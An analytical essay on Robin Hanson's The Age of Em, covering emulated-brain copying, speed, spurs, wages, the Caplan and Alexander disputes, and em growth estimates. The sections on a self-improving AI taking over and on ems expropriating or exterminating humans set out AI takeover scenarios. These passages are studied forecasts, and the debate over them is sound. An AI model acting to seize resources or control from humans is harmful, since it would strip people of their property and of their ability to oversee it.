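# Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: copyable, fast brain emulations and growth without takeover by one mind

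## What an em is, and how copying, speed and spurs work

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson forecasts a society whose workers are computer emulations of human brains, which he calls "ems". Oxford University Press published the book in 2016 and a revised paperback with 18% more text in 2018. Hanson was then an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He had earlier earned degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He focuses on the settled period after ems have taken over most jobs, which he expects to begin within roughly a century and to last perhaps a year or two by ordinary clocks.

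Hanson disagrees with several well-known writers on artificial intelligence who expect a local intelligence explosion. In that scenario, one small project builds an AI that can improve its own design, and each improvement helps it make the next. The system soon outgrows the rest of the world combined and could take over. Hanson's ems also change the world very fast, but as a huge population of competing workers. His forecast depends on how that population comes about.

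### A forecast from one assumption

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make. He then applies standard results from physics, computer science, economics and other fields to a world with ems, one area of life at a time. He uses the answer that looks most likely, and when several look about equally likely, he tends to choose the one that is simplest to analyse. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, partly because supply and demand is the economist's standard tool. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said the other reason was that he wanted to describe what would happen "if we did the least to avoid it", whether or not anyone likes the result.

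Hanson puts the chance that exactly this scenario comes true at much less than one in a thousand. Anders Sandberg quotes his weaker claim in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*. Hanson expects the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they hold. If we treat these minimums as point estimates and assume the analysis is worthless wherever the assumptions fail, they imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold.

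Each detail added to a scenario makes it more compelling but less probable, a risk Sandberg also raises. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson replies that he almost never combines several details to reach a further conclusion, so a reader can reject most of them and keep the rest of the book. That seems fair for the pages on em swearing or cooling pipes, but it doesn't help with copying, wages and spurs, where each step depends on the one before.

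Reviewers also questioned the evidence. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) welcomed the use of social science but found some of the extrapolation strained. For example, Hanson cites a popular article on Amazon's data centres to support a claim about the benefits of large em cities. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander examined one of Hanson's examples of successful long-range forecasting, a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins about life a century later. Alexander judged eight of its 28 predictions at least somewhat correct. That is close to the 30% Hanson claims for himself, though the two figures measure different things.

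### Porting a brain

To make an em, technicians would scan a particular person's brain finely enough to record its cells, their types and their connections. They would then run a computer model in which each cell takes in signals, changes its state and sends signals on as the real cell does. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the model has the same input-output behaviour as the brain. With eyes, ears and a mouth attached, the em talks, argues and works like the person who was scanned, and remembers that person's life up to the scan. Making an em requires cheap parallel computers, fine enough scanning and a good model of every kind of brain cell, none of which was ready when Hanson wrote.

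Hanson compares making an em to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can rewrite the program, which requires understanding it, or write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one. With an emulator, the program runs as before even if nobody knows how it works. Hanson sets aside whether an em would be conscious or would be the same person as the original, because his economic analysis only needs the em to do the job as the original would.

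The analogy also explains his most important restriction, which is that ems are black boxes. An operator can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it and change its speed, but cannot splice one person's musical skill into another person's memories. The exception is a limited stock of mind tweaks, which are small useful changes that do not require understanding how the whole brain works. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, compares them to the way someone who knows no HTML can usually change a web page's background colour with enough prodding. Many tweaks would resemble psychiatric drugs that act on a single brain region and have no side effects on a body.

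This ignorance keeps ems human, so Hanson can apply findings about human workers to them, and it prevents anyone from redesigning a mind wholesale. His scenario also depends on it because ems must arrive before ordinary AI software reaches human level. In Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), Peter McCluskey traced the assumptions he found most uncertain to the idea that human-level intelligence is hard to understand.

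### Copying and the fall in wages

Anyone with blank hardware and an em's file can make a second em. The copy starts with the same memories and habits as the first, then lives a separate life. Alexander's example is a company that needs a thousand programmers. Today it has to find a thousand people and, because good programmers are scarce, outbid other firms for them. With ems, it finds one very able and hard-working programmer and copies her a thousand times.

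Rival firms can do the same with other programmers. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody gains by making another, and each extra copy pushes the wage down. Copying stops once the wage falls close to the cost of running an em, which is an em's subsistence wage. Most of that cost is hardware rent and the energy and cooling to run the hardware, and Hanson expects these two parts to be about equal.

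Hanson says that once ems of 1,000 different people compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful mind tweaks can be applied to them, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the running cost. If hardware and utilities cost one dollar an hour, nearly every em earns less than about four dollars an hour. A lone scanned programmer could hold out for a high price, but not against a thousand rivals. Tweaks presumably increase competition further by bringing more candidates up to the standard of the best.

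Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until most people can barely support themselves. Hanson points out that most humans before the industrial era lived this way, as almost all animals have. Ems on subsistence pay need not be hungry, sick or dirty, though, because a beautiful virtual room takes very little computing power. But they lack time off, because they must pay for every hour of existence, and most do so by working.

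All the copies descended from one original form a clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. In interviews he has given a lower figure, as in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein 2016), where he said most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". Copying causes this concentration. Today a slightly better lawyer can take only so many clients, but her clan could take nearly all of them. Training adds to the concentration, because a clan can spend heavily on a few trainees, copy the one who turns out best and spread the expense over all the copies.

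A questioner at Hanson's talk doubted that copies of a few people could fill most jobs, since buyers value uniqueness and would keep paying for it. Hanson answered that a dozen or so producers dominate most industries, and that employers already put up with more variety among workers than they would like. His answer is an analogy from markets for goods. There is no direct evidence, because no employer has ever been able to hire multiple copies of the same person.

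Limits on copying would be a more serious obstacle. Hanson accepts that ems would earn high wages if there were few enough of them. But keeping their numbers low would require a worldwide authority able to check what every computer is running, and he doubts that governments could build one in time. A basic income would not solve the problem either, because recipients could copy themselves and each copy would have a claim on the fund.

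### What speed buys

On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson named two big features that set ems apart: they can copy themselves and change their speed. Speed is adjustable because a vast number of brain cells work in parallel, so a computer can divide the emulation among many processors and run it faster by adding more. Hanson told Fitch that doubling an em's speed doubles its cost over a range from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Beyond that, he said, extra speed costs disproportionately more.

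A budget that pays for 1,000 ems at human speed could instead pay for one kilo-em, an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed. In a calendar year, the 1,000 ems each live through one year, while the kilo-em lives through 1,000 years. Either way, the buyer gets 1,000 worker-years of subjective time, meaning time as the ems experience it.

The difference appears when the work has to be done in order. Suppose a project takes one mind ten years and every step depends on the last, as when a single designer builds a large software system that nobody else fully understands. With a thousand human-speed ems, one works for ten years and the other 999 cannot help. The kilo-em finishes in a thousandth of the time, about 3.65 days. If the work is instead a thousand unrelated one-year jobs, both purchases finish in a year because they supply the same total labour. The team works side by side, while the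 kilo-em does the jobs one after another at just under nine hours each.

The proportional rule breaks down for very slow ems. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an em at half speed needs half the computing power but just as much memory to hold its mind. Once memory is the main expense, slowing down further saves almost nothing. Hanson estimated that this happens at about one ten-billionth of human speed, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude, based on hardware prices and estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity. Well above that speed, cost still falls roughly in proportion to speed, so an em that retires to 1% of its working speed pays about 1% of what it paid before.

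The speed of light is one of two pressures that settle how fast a working em should run. People react in about a tenth of a second, so they do not notice shorter delays. A kilo-em reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light covers 30 kilometres. A signal has to go out and come back, so Hanson's limit for kilo-ems who want to meet comfortably in virtual reality is 15 kilometres. At 16 times human speed the limit is about 1,000 kilometres, and at a million times the same arithmetic gives 15 metres. Fast ems therefore have to crowd together. They also have little reason to travel. Alexander calculates that a one-hour flight would feel like about forty days to a kilo-em.

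The other pressure favors speed. If the economy doubles every month, as Hanson estimates, jobs change so quickly that a slow em's training is out of date before its career has properly begun. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, experiences more than eighty years in a month. Hanson's best guess is that ems would typically run at about this speed. The guess depends on his uncertain growth estimate, since ems could run slower and live further apart if the economy doubled more slowly. Speeds would also vary by job. Managers and programmers would run fast, while ems who deal with ordinary humans would run at human speed.

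### Spurs

The cheapest labour in this economy comes from spurs. A spur is a copy made for a short task, usually within one workday, that ends or retires when the task is done. Hanson expects spurs to do most em work and to cut its cost by a factor of two or three.

Spurs save the hardware time that other ems use when they aren't working. An emulated brain still needs sleep, so an em that lives from day to day uses hardware all night. Hanson suggests a working day of perhaps 12 subjective hours, so such an em runs two hours for every hour it works. Days off raise that ratio, and with an eight-hour day it would be three to one. A spur starts rested, works, and stops before it needs to sleep. Alexander describes a surgeon who has one good night's sleep and is then copied at the start of every shift, so none of the copies needs to sleep.

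Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers a life of ease, working two hours a day for twenty years. Every morning a thousand copies of the plumber set out, each does one two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. That copy has about 14 waking hours of leisure, while the thousand jobs add up to 2,000 hours of work, so the copies spend over 99% of their combined waking time working.

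When a spur ends or retires, its employer loses whatever it learned about the client, the tools or its own mistakes, except what it hands over as finished work. Spurs therefore suit repairs such as fixing a burst pipe better than research. But Hanson argues that minds also grow less flexible with experience, which limits a useful career to perhaps a subjective century, and every task an em remembers uses up a little of it. So an em would keep a memory only if the lesson is worth the rest and ageing that come with it. Spurs also cause a social problem, since colleagues resent being forgotten. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams together, so that they share the day and then all end or retire together.

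Hanson bases the typical length of a spur's life on research on fatigue. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, he reports that people lose about 0.1% of their mental performance per minute of work and recover about 1% per minute of rest. After an hour, a worker has lost roughly 6% and needs six minutes to recover. People therefore spend about a tenth of the workday on breaks, with an hour or two at most between them. If a task fits into that interval, its spur can end when the first break would be due, so the employer never pays for a break. Hanson concludes that firms would design many tasks to take about a subjective hour. The figures describe humans who resume work after the break, and they leave out the time a new copy needs to take in its instructions, which would favour longer tasks.

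Forgetting can also be the reason for using a spur. Suppose a president wants to start a war for secret reasons and a citizen is sceptical. Each makes a copy, and the two copies go into a sealed "safe", where the president's copy explains the reasons. The citizen's copy sends out only a yes or no, and then both copies end. The citizen learns whether the reasons are convincing without learning what they are. Hanson sees similar uses in auditing, counselling and police work.

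All of this requires ems who are willing to be spurs. Hanson compares a spur to someone at a party who has taken a drug and will remember nothing of the evening. Towards midnight that person could think "I am about to die", but could equally think "that's just me tomorrow", with a gap in memory. Hanson predicts that spurs will take the second view. The comparison is imperfect, because the party-goer wakes up in the same body, whereas a spur's original may be awake next door while the spur is ending. Hanson claims only that the second view "lets you get along in this world", not that it is philosophically correct. His prediction rests on selection. If the prospect horrified most people but not a few hundred very able ones, employers would copy those few hundred, and almost every em alive would share their attitude. Whether employers would also choose ems for docility is a separate dispute.

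## Would ems behave like people, and what would happen to humans?

Hanson relies largely on analogy to predict how ems would live. Because ems are copies of people, he expects them to behave as people usually do in the same situation. For example, he cites research showing that shoppers stay loyal to brands for surprisingly long periods, and takes it as weak evidence that ems will too. Many of his claims about em friendship, politics and family life depend on the same analogy, so they fail if ems stop being much like people.

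Bryan Caplan, Hanson's friend and fellow economist at George Mason University, thinks ems would not be much like people because employers would copy unusually obedient ones. Scott Alexander thinks employers would make ems less human by tweaking their minds after copying them.

### Caplan's case for docile ems

In a critique published in June 2016, Caplan objected that Hanson applies findings about humans in general to a tiny, hand-picked sample of them. He asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In a later post, Caplan set out his reasoning step by step. It rests on four premises:

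1. Humans choose which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up.
2. Few humans will see ems as persons, so neither sympathy nor the law will protect them.
3. Copying reveals what each worker can really do.
4. Docile slaves are the most profitable, because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience.

Caplan concludes that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He sees little reason for this to change, because kinder treatment would cost humans more as the number of ems grew, and ems selected for docility would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

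The premise about ability matters because Caplan thinks the only reason for selfish owners not to rule by terror is that they don't know how much each worker can do. He points out that an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of the slaves. Past owners therefore often added rewards such as cash or better treatment. An em's owner could instead run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and demand the same from every later copy. This would work for repeated tasks with measurable output, but the owner would learn much less from testing a designer or a manager, because their next problem is new and nobody knows the best possible answer.

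In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan expects people to treat ems worse than they treat animals, and more like videogame characters. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or be killed against their will. In *The Future of Slavery*, he expects the first people scanned to be well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery.

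That makes Caplan's starting point less likely, but Hanson accepts that it doesn't settle what happens later. If slavery became legal and someone enslaved even one productive em, copies of that em could fill a whole slave sector. The remaining dispute is therefore whether slavery would be profitable.

### Whether slavery would pay

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour. Employers who want workers to be creative, think carefully or persuade others mostly use other incentives. He says the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not driven by terror. He allows that ems might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and we still understand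 them by analogy with ourselves.

Caplan answers that this research describes workers who are free to quit, so an employer who hurt them would lose them. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't leave, worked under threat of death and soon produced a bomb. Caplan accepts that Soviet and Nazi camp labour was unproductive, but says the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. He is right that we can't learn from modern workplaces how well terror works on people who can't leave. But his only evidence that it works for complex jobs is the bomb project, and he doesn't separate fear from the scientists' other motives.

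Hanson then reviewed the economics of slavery. He found that owners used close control and threats of pain for work such as rowing galleys, mining and picking cotton. In complex jobs, they more often let slaves make decisions and keep some income. Some slaves were mostly free to choose their work but had to make regular payments, much like a person with a debt. Hanson expects most em jobs to be too complex for close control, and thinks a debt would motivate ems about as well as ownership. He also reports that research on choosing employees and slaves puts little emphasis on docility.

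The review has weaknesses. By Hanson's own account, buyers in the American South valued a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which is close to valuing docility. He also put slaves at about 10% of the South's population. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Bradley Hansen, 2016) corrects this to between 25% in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. Slavery was therefore far more common there than Hanson suggested, although plantation work is the kind of labour for which he thinks close control is profitable.

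Hanson also argues that low em wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. An owner gains the difference between what a free em would earn and what an em costs to run. If running an em costs one dollar an hour and a free em earns $1.10, the owner gains ten cents, which has to cover guarding, monitoring and any loss of effort. But Hanson puts wages within a factor of four of running costs, so they could be as high as four dollars an hour, which would leave the owner three dollars. The argument is therefore strong only for jobs whose wages have fallen almost to subsistence.

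Caplan's docile slaves would need little guarding, so even a small margin might be worth having. Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would matter so much only if rebellions were frequent and damaging. Slave owners would then suffer either the rebellions or the lack of initiative that comes with extreme docility, while employers of free ems would avoid both. Caplan's claim that docile slaves earn their owners more than rebellious ones doesn't answer this, because an owner also has to do better than a rival who hires free ems for little more than their running costs. Hanson has the stronger case for complex work, though he concedes that close control would probably be more efficient in some em jobs.

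### The five-page test

Caplan and Hanson disagreed about how much of the book depends on this dispute. In June 2016, Caplan estimated that at least 90% of the book's details are wrong if employers copy robot-like people and enslave them. Hanson thought docility mattered much less and challenged him to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the parts on economics, organisation and sociology, and commented on them passage by passage.

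He agreed, for instance, that copying whole teams would help productive firms displace weaker ones. But he rejected the idea that ems would form clans, since robot-like ems would belong to their owners' teams. He also rejected a passage about ems finding new excuses to escape social pressure, because robot-like ems wouldn't make excuses. Afterwards he revised his estimate to 80% wrong.

Caplan was the only scorer, and he admitted that he wasn't sure how to score the exercise. There was no em society to check against, so he marked each claim by whether he found it plausible. Hanson recounted the marks in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Of the 23 passages Caplan had commented on, Hanson set aside four because Caplan had misread them, quarreled over a word or been unable to judge. Caplan had accepted seven of the remaining 19 and rejected 12, or 63%. Six of the 12 rejections depended on ems being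 robot-like. Hanson says that without those six rejections, the figure would be 31%.

Hanson has an obvious interest in that count too. But both men's figures suggest that Caplan's objection threatens a large part of the social forecast, but not almost all of it. The pages also came from only three of the book's six parts and left out the part on physics, where em personality should matter less.

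### Tweaks and an economy that serves nobody

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander argues that ems could become nearly inhuman workers even if no one owned them. Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate but can be addictive and harm their health. An em has no body to harm, and an employer could apply the effect to selected brain regions and restore a damaged mind from a backup. Alexander expects employers to keep all their workers on a far better version of the drug, and to raise the dose if, for example, an em starts thinking about philosophy while drafting a contract, until their minds can no longer drift from the task.

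Alexander worries even more about control of the brain's reward centres. Surgeons can already stimulate these centres directly in humans, but in an em it would take only a line of code. An em who controlled its own reward centre would stop caring about leisure. If its boss had the controls, it might never want to think about anything but work. He considers that more abject than slavery. Requiring consent would offer little protection, because employers could copy the 1% of people who accept what the other 99% find horrifying.

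Hanson expects the complexity of the brain to limit such changes. In his chapter summaries for the book, he says ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, though they may become less inclined towards art, sex or parenting. But Alexander points out that ems would speed up brain research, because experimenters could test a tweak on thousands of copies of one mind and reload any that died. This is a good reason to doubt that the number of available tweaks would stay small for long, even if nobody could yet design a mind from scratch.

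Alexander believes competition would push these changes towards what he calls an "Ascended Economy", an idea inspired by the writer Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with cheaper or better software and robots. Later, banks run by algorithms own the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company changed in this way, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone's wishes. Alexander thinks heavily tweaked ems would fit into such an economy as easily as robots.

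Readers questioned this, and in *Ascended Economy?* Alexander partly withdrew it. The first companies have to sell to humans, later ones sell to companies that do, and all of them ultimately have human investors. He concluded that economic loops serving nobody would arise only by accident. One company might turn steel into mining robots while another used mining robots to produce steel, and the two could trade forever. Small distortions could also build up along a chain of a hundred companies. Otherwise, most production would still serve humans, even if a vast economy had to find absurd luxuries for a few billion of them. This weakens his claim about the economy as a whole, but not his claim about what employers would do to ems.

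In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks raise productivity even among motivated workers. Mind-wandering distracts people from their current task, but it also helps them notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help with that. Hanson points out that Alexander wrote long essays while working full time as a psychiatrist, and doubts that drugs to suppress sex and distraction would have made Alexander much more productive overall.

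This answer works best for ems with long careers. Spurs, which would do most em work, would often end before they needed a break, and a spur that spends an hour fixing a pipe has little use for office politics. Its employer could give it a stimulant tweak without changing the original. Long-lived ems would then keep the human traits that Hanson finds useful, while spurs might be close to what Alexander describes.

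Hanson offers no long-term assurances about em minds. He later argued in *Can Human-Like Software Win?* that human-like minds have one lasting advantage, which is that language, law and firms already suit them. In an informal poll of his Twitter followers in August 2017, only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds of software once both ran on the same hardware. More expected some entirely new kind of software to win.

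### Humans as retirees

Caplan (2016) estimates that only about 2% of *The Age of Em* is about humans. In Hanson's scenario, humans can no longer compete with ems for wages, except perhaps by serving one another. But they own everything at the start, including the land, shares and patents from which the em economy grows. Hanson expects their share of total wealth to shrink because they invest less skillfully than ems and spend more of their income, though their total wealth still rises very fast. Humans with no assets, charity or government support would probably starve.

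Hanson hopes ems will treat humans the way we treat retired people. We don't kill retirees and take their property, partly because we have social ties to them and partly because doing so would endanger laws and financial systems we all rely on. Ems who plan to retire would have the same reason to protect property. Hanson therefore recommends mixing human and em institutions, so that ems can't easily rob humans without putting their own savings at risk.

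Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in a human year, so even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in one calendar year is around 40%. If the risk is the same in each generation and independent of the others, the chance over 100 generations is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, so Caplan's figure requires roughly 100 generations a year.

Kilo-ems, the typical workers in the book, would live through 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year, so a hundred generations in that time would last only ten subjective years each. With generations of 25 years, about the human length, there are 40 in a year and the risk falls to 18%. Ems would have to run at 2,500 times human speed to fit 100 generations of that length into a year. Em generations could also be much longer than ours, since Hanson expects ems to retire only when they can no longer compete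 with younger ones, which could take up to a few subjective centuries. The table shows results at kilo-em speed for one and two calendar years, because Hanson expects the age of em to last a year or two.

| Length of a generation (subjective years) | Generations per calendar year | Risk in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 10% |

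Caplan gives no evidence for the 0.5%, and the results depend on it just as heavily. It is also doubtful that the risk in each generation is independent of the risk in the others. If ems leave humans alone because everyone's savings depend on the same laws, those laws may protect humans in every generation or fail early. Even so, Caplan is right that a risk too small to trouble one generation of ems could be serious for humans who live through dozens of them.

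Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He said Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. He wrote that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what happens to humans after the first year or two. Caplan asked again whether his own argument was wrong and, if so, why.

On 17 October 2016, Hanson and Caplan debated at the Soho Forum, a debate series in New York. Hanson defended the resolution that robots "will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages". Much of the argument was about the word "dominate". By Caplan's account, Hanson used it to mean being the most important part of something, said that tractors already dominate farming and denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook. Caplan also reported that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30%.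 Hanson replied in a comment on Caplan's post that he had meant at most 30%. Even as an upper limit, 30% is high for an outcome worse than the expropriation in Caplan's calculation.

The debate also returned to which people employers would copy. Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, reported that Hanson expected companies to want the most brilliant workers, even if they were ruthless. Caplan compared making ems to breeding dogs from wolves and asked why anyone would copy people who might kill them. He also doubted that many people would let a scanner destroy their brains. Hanson answered that being scanned would seem more attractive once many others had done it. The audience voted before and after the debate, and equal numbers switched in each direction.

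Caplan does not fear expropriation, because his calculation applies to ems as Hanson imagines them, with human ambitions and a long history of living under human owners. The ems he expects would be docile and own nothing, so humans would keep all the wealth and stay in charge. He compares these humans to a company's shareholders, who control it without doing the work. He calls this a "great outcome", because he doubts that ems would be conscious and thinks they would suffer no more than paper in a shredder. If he is wrong about consciousness, humans would be just as safe, but their wealth would come from an enormous population of slaves who can suffer.

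## Why the em economy would double every month

In Hanson's scenario, the wealth of human investors depends on how fast the em economy grows. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson chooses a doubling time of one month for the em economy, which is 180 times as fast. Caplan calls this Hanson's "single craziest claim".

### Workers from a factory

Today's economy can build machines quickly, but it takes about two decades to raise and educate a worker. Suppose a country doubles its machines and buildings while its workforce stays the same. If capital earns a third of national income and labor earns the rest, a standard production formula gives 2^(1/3) times the old output, a gain of about 26%. Another 26% gain takes twice as much new capital, so growth from investment alone soon slows for lack of workers.

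Ems would remove that shortage because factories could build the hardware they run on. An economy that doubled both its machines and its ems would double its output, and could then double again in the same time. Its growth rate would depend mainly on how quickly it could use its factories, power stations and computers to build another set.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimated that making and retiring workers as needed could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. That would only shorten the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between four and eight. He expected further gains because computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and because computers would improve faster once more people used and studied them. In *The Age of Em*, he gives most weight to how fast factories can make labour.

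Fast minds contribute little to this growth. Hanson's chapter summaries list the idea that they boost growth among the "myths" about the subject. An em's cost rises in proportion to its speed, so faster ems provide no more labour for the same money. Faster thinking also doesn't make a furnace melt steel sooner. It could speed up research, but Hanson argues in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that most innovation happens outside formal research. He also says that where economists have measured it, progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make about ten times as much progress.

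### How long a factory takes to copy itself

Hanson's first estimate uses a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half could be made just as fast, or in about five weeks if the other half took ten times as long. From this and similar estimates, Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing technology could reproduce itself in "a few weeks to a few months".

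The weak point in this argument is that the printer can print only half of its own parts. It also needs plastic, electricity and a building, which come from other industries that would have to double too. A factory that makes its own weight in goods every month builds a second factory only if those goods are the right machines. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that, with current physical technology and abundant AI labour, robots could double in number in about a year, "rather than a month or a decade".

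### Extrapolating from three eras

The second estimate treats history as a sequence of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly steady exponential growth. The forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000 and the industrial economy about every 15. If the next mode speeds up growth by as much as one of the last two did, its doubling time would be 15 years divided by the same factor.

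| Past transition | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming | 250,000 ÷ 1,000 = 250 times | 15 years ÷ 250 = about 3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 1,000 ÷ 15 = 67 times | 15 years ÷ 67 = about 12 weeks |

These doubling times are longer than the book's range of one week to one month. Hanson's article for IEEE Spectrum has the same discrepancy. He divides a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 and reports "a week to a month", but the correct result is three weeks to three months.

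Shorter times do appear in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), a paper Hanson revised in 2000. He fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. The economist Brad De Long had derived the older figures from population estimates. Hanson first added four exponential curves together, then combined three with the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x and y are the old and new modes. If a is 1, the two add up. A larger a makes the switch between them sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry.

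In this fit, the industrial transition is so gradual that it is still under way, and the economy would double every 6.3 years once it is complete. Hanson divided 6.3 years by each of three past speed-ups, including the one from the growth of animal brains to that of forager populations, and got 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. But the world economy has never settled into doubling every 6.3 years. Starting from 15 years instead, the same speed-ups give about three to five weeks, which happens to be close to the month he chose for the book.

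The sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well as the model Hanson prefers, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but gives a very different forecast. It implies a next doubling time of anything from 0.05 years, or about 18 days, to four years. Hanson also tested both models on data up to 1900. The sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model, which gives the fastest forecast, predicted only 22-fold.

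History may not divide into modes. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek cite work that explains a million years of population growth as one continuous acceleration. Hanson tried a curve of this kind, which had an average error of 10% and implied that output would become infinite in 2004. It fits much worse than his model of separate modes, though it has fewer numbers to adjust.

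Even if the modes are real, three of them provide only two transitions between human economies. Two transitions show that large jumps in growth have happened, but are too few to establish how much such jumps vary or whether a third is due. Hanson calls the method "only a weak clue" and uses it because he has few others.

### Why the era would be short

Twelve monthly doublings multiply output by 2¹², or 4,096. After two years, the economy would be almost 17 million times its original size.

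Growth this fast could soon meet physical limits on energy. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface. If energy use doubled every month along with output, the em economy would need all of that sunlight after little more than a year. Hanson expects em hardware to be far more efficient than the human brain, but each halving of the energy needed per unit of output would delay this limit by only one month.

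Hanson expects the em era to be short because eras seem to last for a similar number of doublings. By his count, the economy doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry. At one doubling a month, the em economy would double ten times in ten months.

He reaches a similar figure by asking when ordinary AI software, written or trained without copying a brain, would catch up with ems. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he assumes this would take about three centuries at past rates of progress, or 20 doublings of the economy. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months. If half of the em economy's growth comes from making more ems rather than from innovation, the ten doublings become 20 and the era lasts 20 months. Even ten months would seem like about a thousand years to a typical em.

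This calculation depends heavily on the three-century estimate. If ordinary AI were only 30 years away at normal growth rates when ems arrived, two doublings would remain and the em era could end in two to four months.

### Hanson's earlier growth model

Before the book, Hanson studied the same question with a formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Its production function is

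Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents α, β and γ measure how much each input contributes.

At first, intelligent machines cost too much to be worth building. Ordinary computers do only the jobs where they have a large advantage. This makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise with output. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machines that replace people. These machines multiply quickly, and wages fall along with computer prices.

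Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% and that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year. In steady growth before intelligent machines, the growth rate is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year

Once machines do the work, human population growth no longer matters, and labour's exponent joins that of computers:

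(1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If some jobs stay exclusively human, so that labour's exponent falls to 0.05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months.

In a more detailed version, machines take over jobs one by one, starting where humans have the smallest advantage. In Hanson's example, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years.

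The book's economy doubles 18 times as fast as the one in the model's main example, partly because Hanson deliberately chose conservative assumptions for the model. The model's exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input gives much less than double the output. The model also assumes that technology improves at the same pace however fast the economy grows. Raising the exponents by 20% brings the doubling time below six months. When Hanson instead let technology improve with experience, even a small shift of work from humans to machines could make growth accelerate without end.

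The one-month figure also doesn't come from this model. Hanson assumed in the model that new capital is available instantly, so he left out the time a factory takes to copy itself, which is central to the book's first estimate. The model therefore supports a large jump in growth but can't confirm its size.

### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan expects "literally hundreds of bottlenecks" to hold the em economy back, from zoning rules to shortages of natural resources and good locations. If ems were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual speed. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

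Hanson replies that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably delayed those eras, and he expects regulation to delay the em economy too. But his book describes what happens once people overcome such obstacles, and he thinks the chance to dominate the world would give a city or nation a strong reason to try.

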